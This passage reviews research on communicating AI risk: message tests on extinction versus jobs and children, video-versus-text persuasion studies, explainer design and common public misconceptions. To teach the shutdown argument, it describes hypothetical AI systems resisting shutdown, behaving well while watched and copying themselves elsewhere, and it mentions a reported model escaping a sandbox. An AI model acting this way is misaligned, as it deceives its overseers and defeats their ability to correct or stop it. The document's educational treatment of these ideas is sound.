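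The highest percentages come from the study with the weakest design. In *Effective AI Outreach*, a post from 2023 or later, Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. By contrast, in AI Impacts' main round, 20% of people raised their estimates after reading an argument and 15% lowered them.

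Wilson's material may have been better, but Wilson also relied on participants to report the change themselves, whereas AI Impacts calculated it from two estimates. Participants had to remember how concerned they had been before reading, and demand effects could easily have influenced their answers. Wilson's result is a good reason to test short texts properly, but it does not show that three minutes of reading can persuade four people in five.

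### Extinction or everyday harms?

Even if all of these results are right, talk of extinction may not get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it doesn't, and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want strong rules for advanced AI, but they object to making extinction the message.

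Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapid progress such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues add that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 during news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

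In October 2025, they also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and worst at motivating action. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

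This is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but much weaker evidence about how the messages affect them. One message in every set of four has to lose, so if most people find a message about jobs slightly stronger, a message about extinction can finish last even though it would bring in almost as many signatures, and nobody in the study signed anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, where people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Messages about jobs, the winning theme, may therefore also struggle to mobilise people.

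A theme's score could also depend heavily on a single sentence. One message about mental health, in which somebody describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. The three sentences tested on extinction are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about it.

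The experiments with headlines and articles count against the claim that people reject reminders of death, which is part of the psychological case. The extinction headlines neither failed nor backfired, and Roniger's fear article did no worse than her hopeful one at raising perceived risk. People who read the fear article also reported slightly stronger intentions than the control group to read more about AI risk and to talk about it. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

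They also have to explain *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they count as a success in mobilising the public. They answer that nuclear war was not remote from experience, since many people remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That would explain why viewers could relate to the film, but not why a film full of death didn't drive them away.

The results suggest that people don't reject the extinction message once they have read it. However, the experiments don't test whether enough people would choose to read it, since participants were paid to do so and people outside a study can scroll past.

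The claim that everyday harms feel more pressing has better support. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. A concrete victim also seems to help, since *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that stories about one identifiable person raised concern more than stories built on statistics. The polling that Trippenbach and colleagues cite is less decisive. In a June 2025 survey across five countries, 57% of people worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but in other polls they cite, around 60% are concerned about losing control of AI. The public apparently worries about all of these, and the dispute is over which worry would make people act.

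To settle that, researchers would have to give messages about extinction and about immediate harms to separate groups and count what people did next. Hoes and Gilardi came close. They had groups read each kind of message, and in at least one study they asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development. But they were studying whether messages about extinction distract people from immediate harms, and they don't report in the main text who signed.

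Trippenbach and colleagues give another reason for people who fear extinction to accept their advice. Anger about a chatbot that harmed a child could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and the same rules would help against more dangerous systems. They admit that such a campaign could also achieve only age limits for chatbots. Either way, it would do little for someone trying to teach AI-safety arguments, because people can sign a petition about jobs without hearing why an AI system might resist being switched off.

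Their advice may also become outdated quickly. They ranked the messages in October 2025 and assumed that an AI out of human control was remote from anything people had experienced. By Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, rogue AI agents had been in the news for weeks, so a message about losing control might no longer seem so abstract.

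## Do videos about AI risk change minds more than articles do?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned newcomers to either watch a video about AI risk or read the same argument. The 2026 reading experiment by Hou and colleagues had no video version. The closest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, which surveyed people about real news clips and articles in 2022 and 2023 and reported an advantage for video. By 2021, researchers had run much larger experiments on other political subjects, using the same words in both formats, and found video only slightly more persuasive.

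### Ten surveys in December 2022

Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study for the Existential Risk Observatory. She recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. In each survey, participants answered questions before and after seeing a single video or article.

Participants ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. Georgiadis counted them as more aware of the risk if they moved AI up their list or added it. Participants also gave an extinction estimate for the same period.

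On average, 40% of participants became more aware by this measure, from 26% for the least effective item to 64% for the most effective. The average extinction estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did (p < 0.01). *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), written for the Observatory, lists the ten items as three videos and seven articles. If the 4.8 points are a simple difference between two averages, estimates rose by about 10.2 points after a video and 5.4 after an article.

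The awareness measure overstates the effect of every item, because people who have just watched a clip about AI wiping out humanity will probably think of AI when a survey asks what could wipe out humanity. Carla, who thinks that robots will hate us, would count as more aware. Georgiadis similarly counted a rise in someone's extinction estimate as an effect and a fall as no effect. Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on Otto's post that this hides anybody who became less worried, as some people did in AI Impacts' survey. He suggested using the change in the average estimate, which includes them.

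Georgiadis had no control group, so she couldn't tell how much of the 6.8-point rise would have happened without any message. This matters less for comparing the two formats, because video viewers and article readers both answered twice and could both guess what the researcher hoped to see. If this affected both groups about equally, the effect cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other.

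The bigger problem is that the videos and articles differed in much more than format. One video was a collection of warnings from Elon Musk, another came from the YouTuber PewDiePie, and the third was a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's fears. Three of the seven articles came from Dutch newspapers, so Dutch participants probably read those while Americans watched the videos. If Americans raise their estimates more readily than Dutch people, that difference would look like an advantage for video.

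The CNN report did so well that the Observatory later called it an outlier. In the comments on Otto's post, Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation might explain its success. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects. Kraus thought Barrat might simply be a very good speaker.

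With only three videos, one good speaker could account for the whole advantage. If one video had raised estimates by about 20 points and the other two had done no better than the average article, the videos would still have averaged 10.2. The p-value accounts for chance in which people took part, but not in which videos Georgiadis chose.

She did not follow up with participants. The Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist, but that share may differ between videos and articles.

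Estimates rose by 4.3 points more among women than men, and by 3.0 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among people with other levels of education. Peter Wildeford commented that Prolific's participants are unusually liberal and educated. If graduates do respond more, the 6.8-point rise overstates how much the general public's estimates would rise.

### Seven more surveys in April 2023

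The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again 50 per item, and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. By then ChatGPT had been out for several months, and at least 80% of the people in every survey had heard of it.

| Item | Format | More aware | Rise in extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
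| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | Video | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | Video | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, on AI "going rogue" | Video | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News, on the White House's response | Video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Article | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy | Article | – | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, on an AI "godfather" | Article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

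The Observatory's list gives the format of only the Fox items. A library catalogue records The Economist's *How to stop AI going rogue* (2023) as a video, and Stern Strategy, a speakers' agency, lists the CNBC item among Marcus's broadcast clips.

The videos in the table raised extinction estimates by an average of 8.5 points, compared with 6.3 for the articles. Concern rose almost equally, by 1.25 points after the videos and 1.17 after the articles.

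An article by Yudkowsky that argued for shutting down advanced AI development raised extinction estimates more than any other item. Without it, the other two articles would average 4 points and the advantage of video would grow to 4.5, close to the 4.8 in the first study. Because the result depends so much on one article, it is weak evidence about articles in general.

The two Fox News items offer the fairest comparison because they came from the same outlet, although they covered different topics. The video raised the extinction estimate by about 8 points and the article by about 4, but the article raised concern slightly more, by 0.9 points against 0.7. The video's larger effect on the extinction estimate is odd, because the video reports how the White House responded to concerns about AI development, while in the article a pioneer of AI says it is "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe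 out humanity.

A few extreme answers may be the reason. The Observatory notes that the median rose very little in both Fox surveys and suggests that some people gave much higher numbers. If five of the 50 viewers had gone from 10% to 90% and nobody else had changed their answer, the average would have risen by 8 points, but the median would probably have barely moved.

The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, an invented but plausible figure. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 6 points either way, more than the 4 points separating the two Fox items. The groups also differed from the start, with 62% of video viewers expressing some trust in Fox News, compared with 55% of article readers.

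The Existential Risk Observatory also asked about a six-month pause in training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The share who said laboratories should pause rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the US government to impose a pause if laboratories didn't rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a pause by the laboratories was highest after the CNN and CNBC videos, at 54% for both. But both videos argue explicitly for a pause, so this result may owe more to what Russell and Marcus said than to the video format.

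Participants also rated how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The largest reported rise was 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, for both CNN's video and Yudkowsky's article. The rise was 0.3 for the Fox video and 0.1 for the Fox article. The question measures likelihood of voting rather than support for a pause, since someone who opposes a pause could also become more determined to vote.

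### Trust, length and a changing public

The Observatory attributes much of the variation between items to trust. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, and people generally became more aware after items from outlets they trusted.

That is plausible, but Fox News was the only less trusted outlet in the second study, and its items also differed from the others in subject and speaker. The extinction estimates don't fit the explanation well either, because the Fox video did as well as The Economist's, and the Time article by Barten and Yampolskiy did no better than the Fox article. A researcher could test the explanation directly by showing everyone the same clip and changing only the outlet's logo.

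When the Observatory combined both studies, longer articles tended to raise awareness more. The Washington Post's article was an exception, as it was about as long as one in the online magazine Salon but raised awareness much less. Length made less difference for videos. Longer items may raise awareness more because they have room to explain more, but the Observatory did not compare long and short versions of the same item.

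Both studies predate most of the rise in public awareness of AI risk. Before watching or reading anything, 7% of Americans in the December 2022 study named AI among three possible causes of human extinction, as did 12% in April 2023. In later surveys of about 300 Americans each, the share rose to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The Observatory warns that the method is rough and that some participants don't take the questions seriously, but the share has clearly risen.

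In 2022, about 93 of every 100 American participants could count as more aware just by adding AI to their list, compared with only about 66 now. A clip that introduced many people to the idea in 2022 might only remind people of it today, and nobody has checked whether video still has an advantage.

### The same words on screen and on paper

Researchers have to keep everything else the same to find out what video itself contributes. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) did this in two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips. The first experiment used 48 political advertisements about issues such as climate change and the minimum wage. The second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19, including a handwashing demonstration.

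Each person saw three or four messages. For each message, they were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or receive nothing. They then rated how far they agreed with the message's main claim. Those who had watched or read the message also rated whether the events in it had really happened. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they rated whether he had actually said tuition should be free and, separately, whether they agreed.

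| Difference in standard deviations | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more, video against transcript | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with the claim, transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

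Video made people clearly more confident that the events had happened but only slightly more likely to agree with the claim. The results for agreement and sharing practically rule out an average advantage for video above 0.16 standard deviations. The pattern did not depend on one or two unusual clips. The smallest advantage for any clip in believability was larger than the largest in agreement, although the statistical model makes the clips look more alike by pulling their results slightly towards the average. Age, party and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

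Video's advantage can fairly be called "minimal" in absolute terms, but the transcripts didn't persuade people much either. In the first experiment, reading a transcript shifted agreement by 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and watching the video instead added another 0.08, so the video's total effect was about twice the transcript's.

The doubling probably overstates video's advantage over a good article. The text it was compared with was a transcript with descriptions of camera shots, which few people would choose to read, and Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a proper news article or opinion piece might be more persuasive. The participants were also better suited to video than the general public, because only 4,629 of the 7,982 people who agreed to take part in the first experiment passed technical checks confirming that they could watch video.

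These results suggest that the Observatory's first study overestimated the advantage of video. If extinction estimates have a standard deviation of about 25 points, an advantage of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations would be 2 to 3 points. The first study's 4.8 points would be about 0.19 standard deviations, above the limit of 0.16. This conversion is rough, because agreeing with a claim about the minimum wage is different from estimating the chance of extinction. Still, differences in speaker and content seem more likely to explain the extra points than anything special about AI videos. The second study's advantage of about 2 points is more consistent with these results, but seven items are too few to be strong evidence.

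A newer experiment found no advantage for video. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when its second version appeared in September, compares four ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario. Participants received an AI-generated video, a long text with AI-generated pictures, a long text without pictures, or a short text. The video's effects on emotions and policy preferences were statistically indistinguishable from those of the plain long text and marginally weaker than those of the illustrated text, although the researchers had expected the video to have the strongest effects.

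All three long versions beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than whether people watched or read it. This agrees with what the Observatory observed about longer articles, though the increase in concern from Clearer Thinking's longer descriptions of AI worries was too small to distinguish from chance. For someone with a small budget, an illustrated article looks like a sensible alternative to a video. However, the AI-generated footage may have looked artificial, and a video with a skilled animator or a trusted presenter might do better.

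### Why believing a video is not agreeing with it

Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that video seems more believable because people find it easier to take in and tend to judge information as truer when it is easy to process. Another, simpler reason is that a viewer sees Sanders and hears his voice, whereas a reader has to trust whoever wrote the transcript.

Neither reason has much to do with whether Sanders is right. A viewer may be certain that he called for free tuition and still think it would cost too much. Most people also already have opinions on such a familiar subject, and one more clip gives them little reason to change them.

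Something similar probably happens with the AI-safety argument. A video of Stuart Russell warning that people could lose control of AI is strong evidence that he gave the warning. To support the claim itself, the video has to give reasons to think that training can produce unintended goals and that a capable system would resist correction, and Russell's reasons are the same in print. Nobody can film a future catastrophe, and viewers know that an animated scene of machines taking over a city is made up.

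Video may help more when the disagreement is about whether something has already happened. If a newcomer doubts that any AI system has ever broken out of a test, a screen recording of one doing it, with an engineer explaining each step, could be more convincing than a written summary. This is a guess based on the believability results, and no experiment has tested it on AI risk.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence of messages about AI risk worked with all of its focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people typically turn a dial up or down as they follow a message, so researchers can see which moments they like. The sequence began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox" (a closed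 test environment) and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Footage might help most in the second stage, and recent events give filmmakers more material for it. But a dial test measures how people react during a message, and this result doesn't show whether they would have reacted differently to the same sequence in print.

### More effect per viewer, or more viewers

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to watch or read something, so the results describe the effect on people who have already started. Outside a study, the total effect also depends on how many people start and how many finish.

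As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people open an article and 40% finish it, while 50,000 people start a video and 30% finish it. Finishing the article raises a person's extinction estimate by 2 points on average, and finishing the video raises it by 3. The article's total effect is 8,000 points across 4,000 people, and the video's is 45,000 points across 15,000 people. The video's total is more than five times larger, mainly because more people started it. If the audience sizes were swapped, the article's total would be 40,000 points and the video's 9,000.

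Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that people scrolling through social media may be more likely to stop for a video than for text. If so, video could have a large effect on public opinion even with a small advantage per viewer. They measured only whether people said they would share a message, and video raised that by just 0.08 standard deviations. They recommend experiments on social media platforms, where researchers could see what people actually watch and share.

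Cost matters too. If the video in the example cost as much as ten articles, and each article had 10,000 readers who read none of the others, the articles would produce 80,000 points and the video 45,000. An organisation choosing between them needs to know how many additional people the video would reach for the same money, which a study can't measure if it assigns everyone something to watch or read.

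## Do explainer videos produce understanding, or only a feeling of it?

No published study appears to have tested what viewers of an AI-safety video understood. Researchers have asked viewers how worried they are, how likely they think extinction is and whether they support a pause, but not why an AI system might resist shutdown. Georgiadis's 2022 surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory included open-ended questions, according to *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Marking the answers against the steps of the argument could have provided some evidence of understanding, but both main measures were about beliefs.

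The best available evidence suggests that a good video can teach people how something works, but that viewers are poor judges of whether they have learned it. This evidence comes from other subjects, mainly physics, mechanics and psychology, so applying it to AI safety is an inference.

### How a video teaches

The psychologist Richard Mayer has studied for decades how people learn from words and pictures. In a typical experiment, students watch a narrated animation of a tyre pump and then answer troubleshooting questions that the narration didn't cover. Mayer (2023), in *Research-Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction*, reports that across 13 comparisons, students who learned from words and pictures did much better on questions of this kind than students who learned from words alone, with a median effect of d = 1.35.

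Mayer's explanation is that people process words and pictures through separate channels, and that each channel can handle only a little at a time. To understand the pump, a student has to pick out the important parts, work out how each affects the next, and connect the words with the pictures. A well-designed video leaves the student enough capacity to do this. Mayer's group has tested many ways of helping:

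| Design choice | Median effect (d) | Tests in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Show each picture while the narrator describes it | 1.31 | 8 of 8 |
| Speak the words instead of printing them | 1.00 | 18 of 19 |
| Cut interesting but irrelevant material | 0.86 | 18 of 19 |
| Introduce the key terms first | 0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Highlight the important points and their order | 0.70 | 26 of 28 |
| Split the lesson into parts that viewers start themselves | 0.67 | 7 of 7 |

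In one experiment, students learned more about lightning when they could press "continue" after every ten seconds of an animation. In another, adding short clips of real lightning strikes made students worse at applying what they had learned. Footage from *The Terminator* might have the same effect in a video about AI.

These effects are very large, but they all come from Mayer and his colleagues. They also don't show that a video teaches better than an article, because some of the 13 comparisons tested illustrated text against plain text. An animator can show a tyre pump's piston pushing air through a valve, but has to invent a picture for an AI system's goal, and that picture could mislead viewers, as glowing red eyes would by suggesting anger.

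### Students and casual viewers

*Video Improves Learning in Higher Education* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2021) gives a more modest estimate, combining 105 randomised trials from many research groups, with 7,776 students in total. Replacing existing teaching with video improved learning by 0.28 standard deviations, and adding video to existing teaching improved it by 0.80. The smaller figure is the better guide to the effect of the format itself, since students who get video on top of their course usually get more teaching as well. Noetel and colleagues caution that biases in the experiments and in publication may have affected the results. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the findings apply only to learning that needs lower-level thinking, which would exclude much of the thinking needed to follow an argument.

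Students also have reasons to persist that casual viewers lack. They may face an exam, and they can ask a teacher about what they didn't follow. Someone on a phone who comes across a video about AI can stop watching at the first difficult sentence.

Even students drop out when the stakes are low. *Saying the wrong thing* (Muller, Bewes and colleagues, 2008) describes an online experiment with 678 physics students at the University of Sydney, who earned one mark towards an assignment for visiting the website. The researchers excluded 116 students for not finishing the final test and another 30 for not watching the whole video, together more than a fifth of the students, although the videos lasted only 7 to 11 minutes.

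### When the clearer video taught less

Derek Muller, who led the experiment, wanted to know whether a video should mention common mistakes. For example, once a ball has left a juggler's hand, gravity is the only force on it (ignoring air resistance), but many students believe that the force of the throw stays in the ball and carries it upwards until that force runs out.

After the exclusions, 364 students remained, each of whom had been randomly assigned to watch one of four videos. All four explained the same correct physics, and the first contained nothing else. The second added interesting facts that the test didn't cover. In the third, the speaker stated common misconceptions and explained why they were wrong. The fourth was a scripted dialogue in which a student voiced the same misconceptions and a tutor questioned them. Students took the same 26-question test before and after watching.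 The videos directly stated the answers to 12 questions, and the other 14 required students to apply the ideas to new situations.

| Video | Length (min:s) | Average gain (out of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 7:02 | 1.77 |
| Explanation with extra facts | 11:22 | 2.41 |
| Misconceptions stated and refuted | 9:33 | 4.41 |
| Dialogue with a confused student | 11:22 | 4.77 |

Compared with the plain explanation, the refutation had an effect of d = 0.79 and the dialogue d = 0.83. Their extra length could explain some of this, but the dialogue also beat the video with extra facts, which was just as long, by about 0.56 standard deviations.

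The extra facts did no detectable harm, although Mayer's research suggests they should have. Muller and colleagues suggest that interesting asides may keep people's attention when they watch in their own time. If so, makers of YouTube explainers have less reason than lecturers to cut all such asides.

*Tackling misconceptions in introductory physics using multimedia presentations* (Muller and Sharma, 2007) explains why a clear explanation can fail. A student who already has a mistaken idea hears familiar words about a familiar situation, assumes she already knows the material, and stops paying close attention. Some students reported afterwards that the video had presented their misconception as correct. In a later experiment, students reported putting more mental effort into the videos that discussed misconceptions. *Raising cognitive load with linear multimedia to promote conceptual change*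 (Muller, Sharma and Reimann, 2008) describes this as adding useful mental work, whereas much earlier research had focused on removing useless mental work.

The students' confidence in their answers didn't reflect how much they had learned. It rose by 0.6 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale whichever video they watched, even though those who saw the misconceptions learned about twice as much. This weakens Kestin and Soares's suggestion that growing confidence after their Harvard talk was a sign of real changes in belief, since confidence may rise after almost any competent presentation.

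Students' comments were even more misleading. *Helll-ooo! Watching Videos Does Not Necessarily Lead to Learning* (THE Journal, 2015) reports that students who watched the plain explanation told Muller it was "clear" and "easy to understand", while those who watched the dialogue called it "confusing". *Khan Academy and the Effectiveness of Science Videos*, a blog post about Muller's own video on the research, adds that students never described the dialogue as clear. A producer who asks a test audience which of two drafts is clearer could easily pick the one that teaches less.

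The misconception videos still fell far short of solving the problem. Students in the beginners' course gained more from them than from the plain explanation, but their median score on the final test, across all four videos, was only 23%, compared with 85% for the advanced students. Newcomers to AI safety probably resemble the beginners more than the advanced students.

Muller's tutor can also rely on settled physics when correcting the student. The AI-safety argument isn't settled, so a video that treated Thorstad's objections as a beginner's mistake would misinform viewers about the state of the debate.

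### Easy to follow and easy to trust

A simple explanation can also make people too sure of their own judgement. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues have studied this "easiness effect" in experiments with written texts. In one, described in The Psychologist, people read about a scientific claim either in the mainstream press, such as the German tabloid Bild, or in digests for experts. Those who read the press articles agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert.

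The effect seems to extend to animation. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025), psychologists at the University of Cologne showed 179 non-psychology students four short animated summaries of psychology studies. Each student saw summaries written either in plain language or in the technical wording of the original abstracts. On seven-point scales, students who saw the plain versions rated them as more trustworthy (5.16 against 4.56) and felt better able to judge whether the study was right (3.52 against 3.11). They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information.

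The researchers did not test what the students had understood, so those who saw the plain versions may have felt more able to judge the studies because they understood them better. Their average of 3.52 was also below the middle of the scale, which does not suggest overconfidence. The result does show that clearer wording makes a study seem more credible, even though the study itself is no better.

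Other evidence is mixed. The Cologne paper cites a 2024 study by Mohajerzad and colleagues in which professionals who read an easy text felt less dependent on experts. It also cites a 2023 study by Jonas and colleagues in which easier wording had no significant effect on credibility. In a 2021 experiment by Scharrer's group, the effect appeared only when a text agreed with what readers already believed. By September 2026, most Americans were already concerned about AI threatening human survival, so a simple, alarming video may make many of them surer of their own judgement, and a simple, reassuring one could do the same for people who already think the danger is absurd.

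Warning people about the easiness effect doesn't seem to help. Half the Cologne students first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining it, which made no detectable difference to their ratings. Discussing misconceptions may not make viewers more modest either. Muller's students who saw misconceptions discussed gained as much confidence as those who didn't, though they also learned more, so their confidence was better justified.

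### What newcomers object to

To use Muller's method, the makers of an AI-safety video need to know what mistakes newcomers make. The best starting point is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It surveyed 1,101 Americans about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. The survey probably dates from 2023, since one person described a 1984 paper as 39 years old.

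| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it isn't sentient | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

People could give more than one reason. Most of the reasons are not misconceptions that a tutor could correct. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent, for example, may fully understand the AI-safety argument. "Not yet" is harder to classify. It may well be true of the systems people had used in 2023, but many respondents concluded from it alone that nobody needed to worry, without explaining why there would be time to act later.

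The clearest mistakes are that AI can only do what somebody programmed it to do, that it would need feelings to resist people, and that it would need a body to harm them. These fall under three of the reasons in the table, which at most 14% of those who disagreed gave. That figure overstates how many people were mistaken, because some people who mentioned control meant that governments could regulate AI, which is a reasonable position. A video that corrected every factual mistake would therefore not address most of the stated objections.

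But misconceptions are probably more common than this. In August 2025, a third of US adults thought that programmers had written rules for what AI systems do, so many people may hold this belief without raising it as an objection. Rethink Priorities also analysed only the answers of people who disagreed. Carla, who thinks robots will hate us, would have agreed with the statement, so Rethink Priorities would not have counted her misunderstanding.

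### "Why not just switch it off?"

One respondent admitted to not fully understanding AI and wondered why the computer running it "cannot just be shut off". An explainer in the style of Muller's dialogue could answer using an imaginary AI system that handles bookings for a hotel chain and whose only goal is to fill as many rooms as possible.

1. A student says that if the system causes trouble, somebody can unplug it. The tutor agrees that this works for ordinary software.
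2. The tutor asks what the system would lose. The student says it would lose nothing, because it has no feelings. The tutor then asks how many rooms it will fill once it is off, and a counter on the screen drops to zero. The student realises that the system has a reason to stay on even though it isn't afraid of anything.
3. The student objects that it still can't stop anyone from reaching the plug. The tutor asks when people would reach for it, and the student says they would do so when they saw it misbehave. A capable system could work that out too. It might behave well while people were watching and meanwhile copy itself to other computers.
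4. The student suggests building it to accept shutdown. The tutor explains that researchers are working on this, but that developers train systems and can't be sure what goals they will end up with. The tutor adds that some philosophers doubt a system would resist shutdown just because resisting would be useful.

The second step includes the concession that the system has no feelings and shows that the argument doesn't depend on them. The counter follows Mayer's advice to show a picture while the words describe it. A shot of a menacing robot would defeat the step's purpose. The fourth step leaves the student with an open question because researchers still disagree.

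Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, addresses a similar question in *AI "Stop Button" Problem* (2017), on the YouTube channel Computerphile. He imagines a robot that is making tea and is about to run over a baby. Its owner reaches for the stop button, and the robot fights back because it can't make tea once it has stopped. Miles then considers an obvious fix, making the robot value a press of the button as much as the tea, but the robot then presses the button itself straight away because that is easier.

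This is close to Muller's refutation, since Miles raises ideas that viewers are likely to have and shows where they go wrong. He also explains in more depth than the hotel example why it is hard to build a system that accepts shutdown. But the example of a robot with a button may lead viewers to picture a single machine in a room and miss how the point applies to software that can copy itself. AIsafety.info, a small team that teaches the public about AI risk, has also planned a 12-minute overview with Miles and intends to build it around its audience's existing beliefs and objections.

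These three questions would test whether viewers of any of these videos had understood the point or only remembered the example:

1. *An AI system with no feelings is translating a library of old books. Engineers plan to turn it off tonight, when half the books will still be untranslated. Why might it have a reason to stop them?* A good answer is that the other half would stay untranslated. "It doesn't want to die" misses the point.
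2. *Another system's only goal is to finish the page it is on, and engineers always let it finish before they turn it off. Does it have the same reason to resist?* It doesn't, because shutdown no longer gets in the way of its goal. Someone who has memorised "AI systems resist shutdown" will say yes.
3. *A friend says that people have always managed to switch off AI systems that misbehaved, so they always will. What might the friend be overlooking?* A more capable system could hide its misbehaviour, or copy itself elsewhere, before anybody decided to act. Carla might answer that future systems will hate us.

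Ben, who understands the argument and rejects it, could get all three right, since none of them asks whether such systems will ever exist.

Researchers could also use a longer test of this kind to repeat Muller's experiment with AI safety. One group would watch the hotel dialogue and another would watch a plain explanation of the same length. If the difference were 0.56 standard deviations, as in Muller's study, about 50 people per group would be enough to detect it reliably. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 200 per group.

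## Does a story persuade better than an argument?

Muller's physics students learned more from a conversation between a tutor and a confused student than from a plain explanation, but those two characters existed only to deliver the lesson. A short story or film also gives its characters lives and problems that an audience can care about. Such stories persuade people more than no message does. They are also slightly better than a leaflet or essay on the same subject at changing attitudes and intentions, but little or no better at changing beliefs.

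Most of this evidence is about health. No published experiment appears to have compared a story with a plain statement of the AI-safety argument. The closest studies are a survey experiment on other dangers of AI and a field experiment in which researchers emailed American politicians about AI policy.

### How a story might get past objections

An essay can explain in one sentence why the imaginary hotel-booking system has a reason to avoid shutdown. In a story, a night manager called Priya might notice that somebody keeps cancelling the engineers' visits, stay late to find out who, and trace the cancellations to the booking system.

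Priya's story could persuade a reader in several ways that the essay could not. The reader wants to know who is cancelling the visits and stops noticing the room around them. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation", and Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published a widely used scale for measuring it in 2000. *The Impact of Narrative Strategy on Promoting HPV Vaccination among College Students* quotes a definition of transportation as an "integrative melding of attention, imagery, and feelings".

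The reader may also identify with Priya, which means seeing events from her position and sharing her feelings. If she is sensible and doesn't frighten easily, her alarm gives the reader a reason to be alarmed.

Both kinds of involvement are supposed to reduce counterarguing, which means thinking up objections to a message. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, explain that people who notice a writer trying to change their minds feel pressure and push back. Someone reading the essay might immediately ask why nobody pulls the plug, while someone following Priya may not notice an attempt to persuade them. If they have come to trust her, they are also more willing to accept what she finds.

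Vividness could also matter, because a cancelled appointment is easier to picture than "a reason to resist shutdown". Characters can also set an example. If Priya reports what she found and her company listens, a reader may conclude that speaking up is worthwhile.

Even if an advocate welcomes fewer objections, a teacher has reason to worry that a gripping plot may discourage readers from raising them. Like the student in Muller's dialogue, a reader who stops to ask why Priya doesn't just pull the plug is doing the thinking that the AI-safety argument requires.

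### Do the mechanisms hold up?

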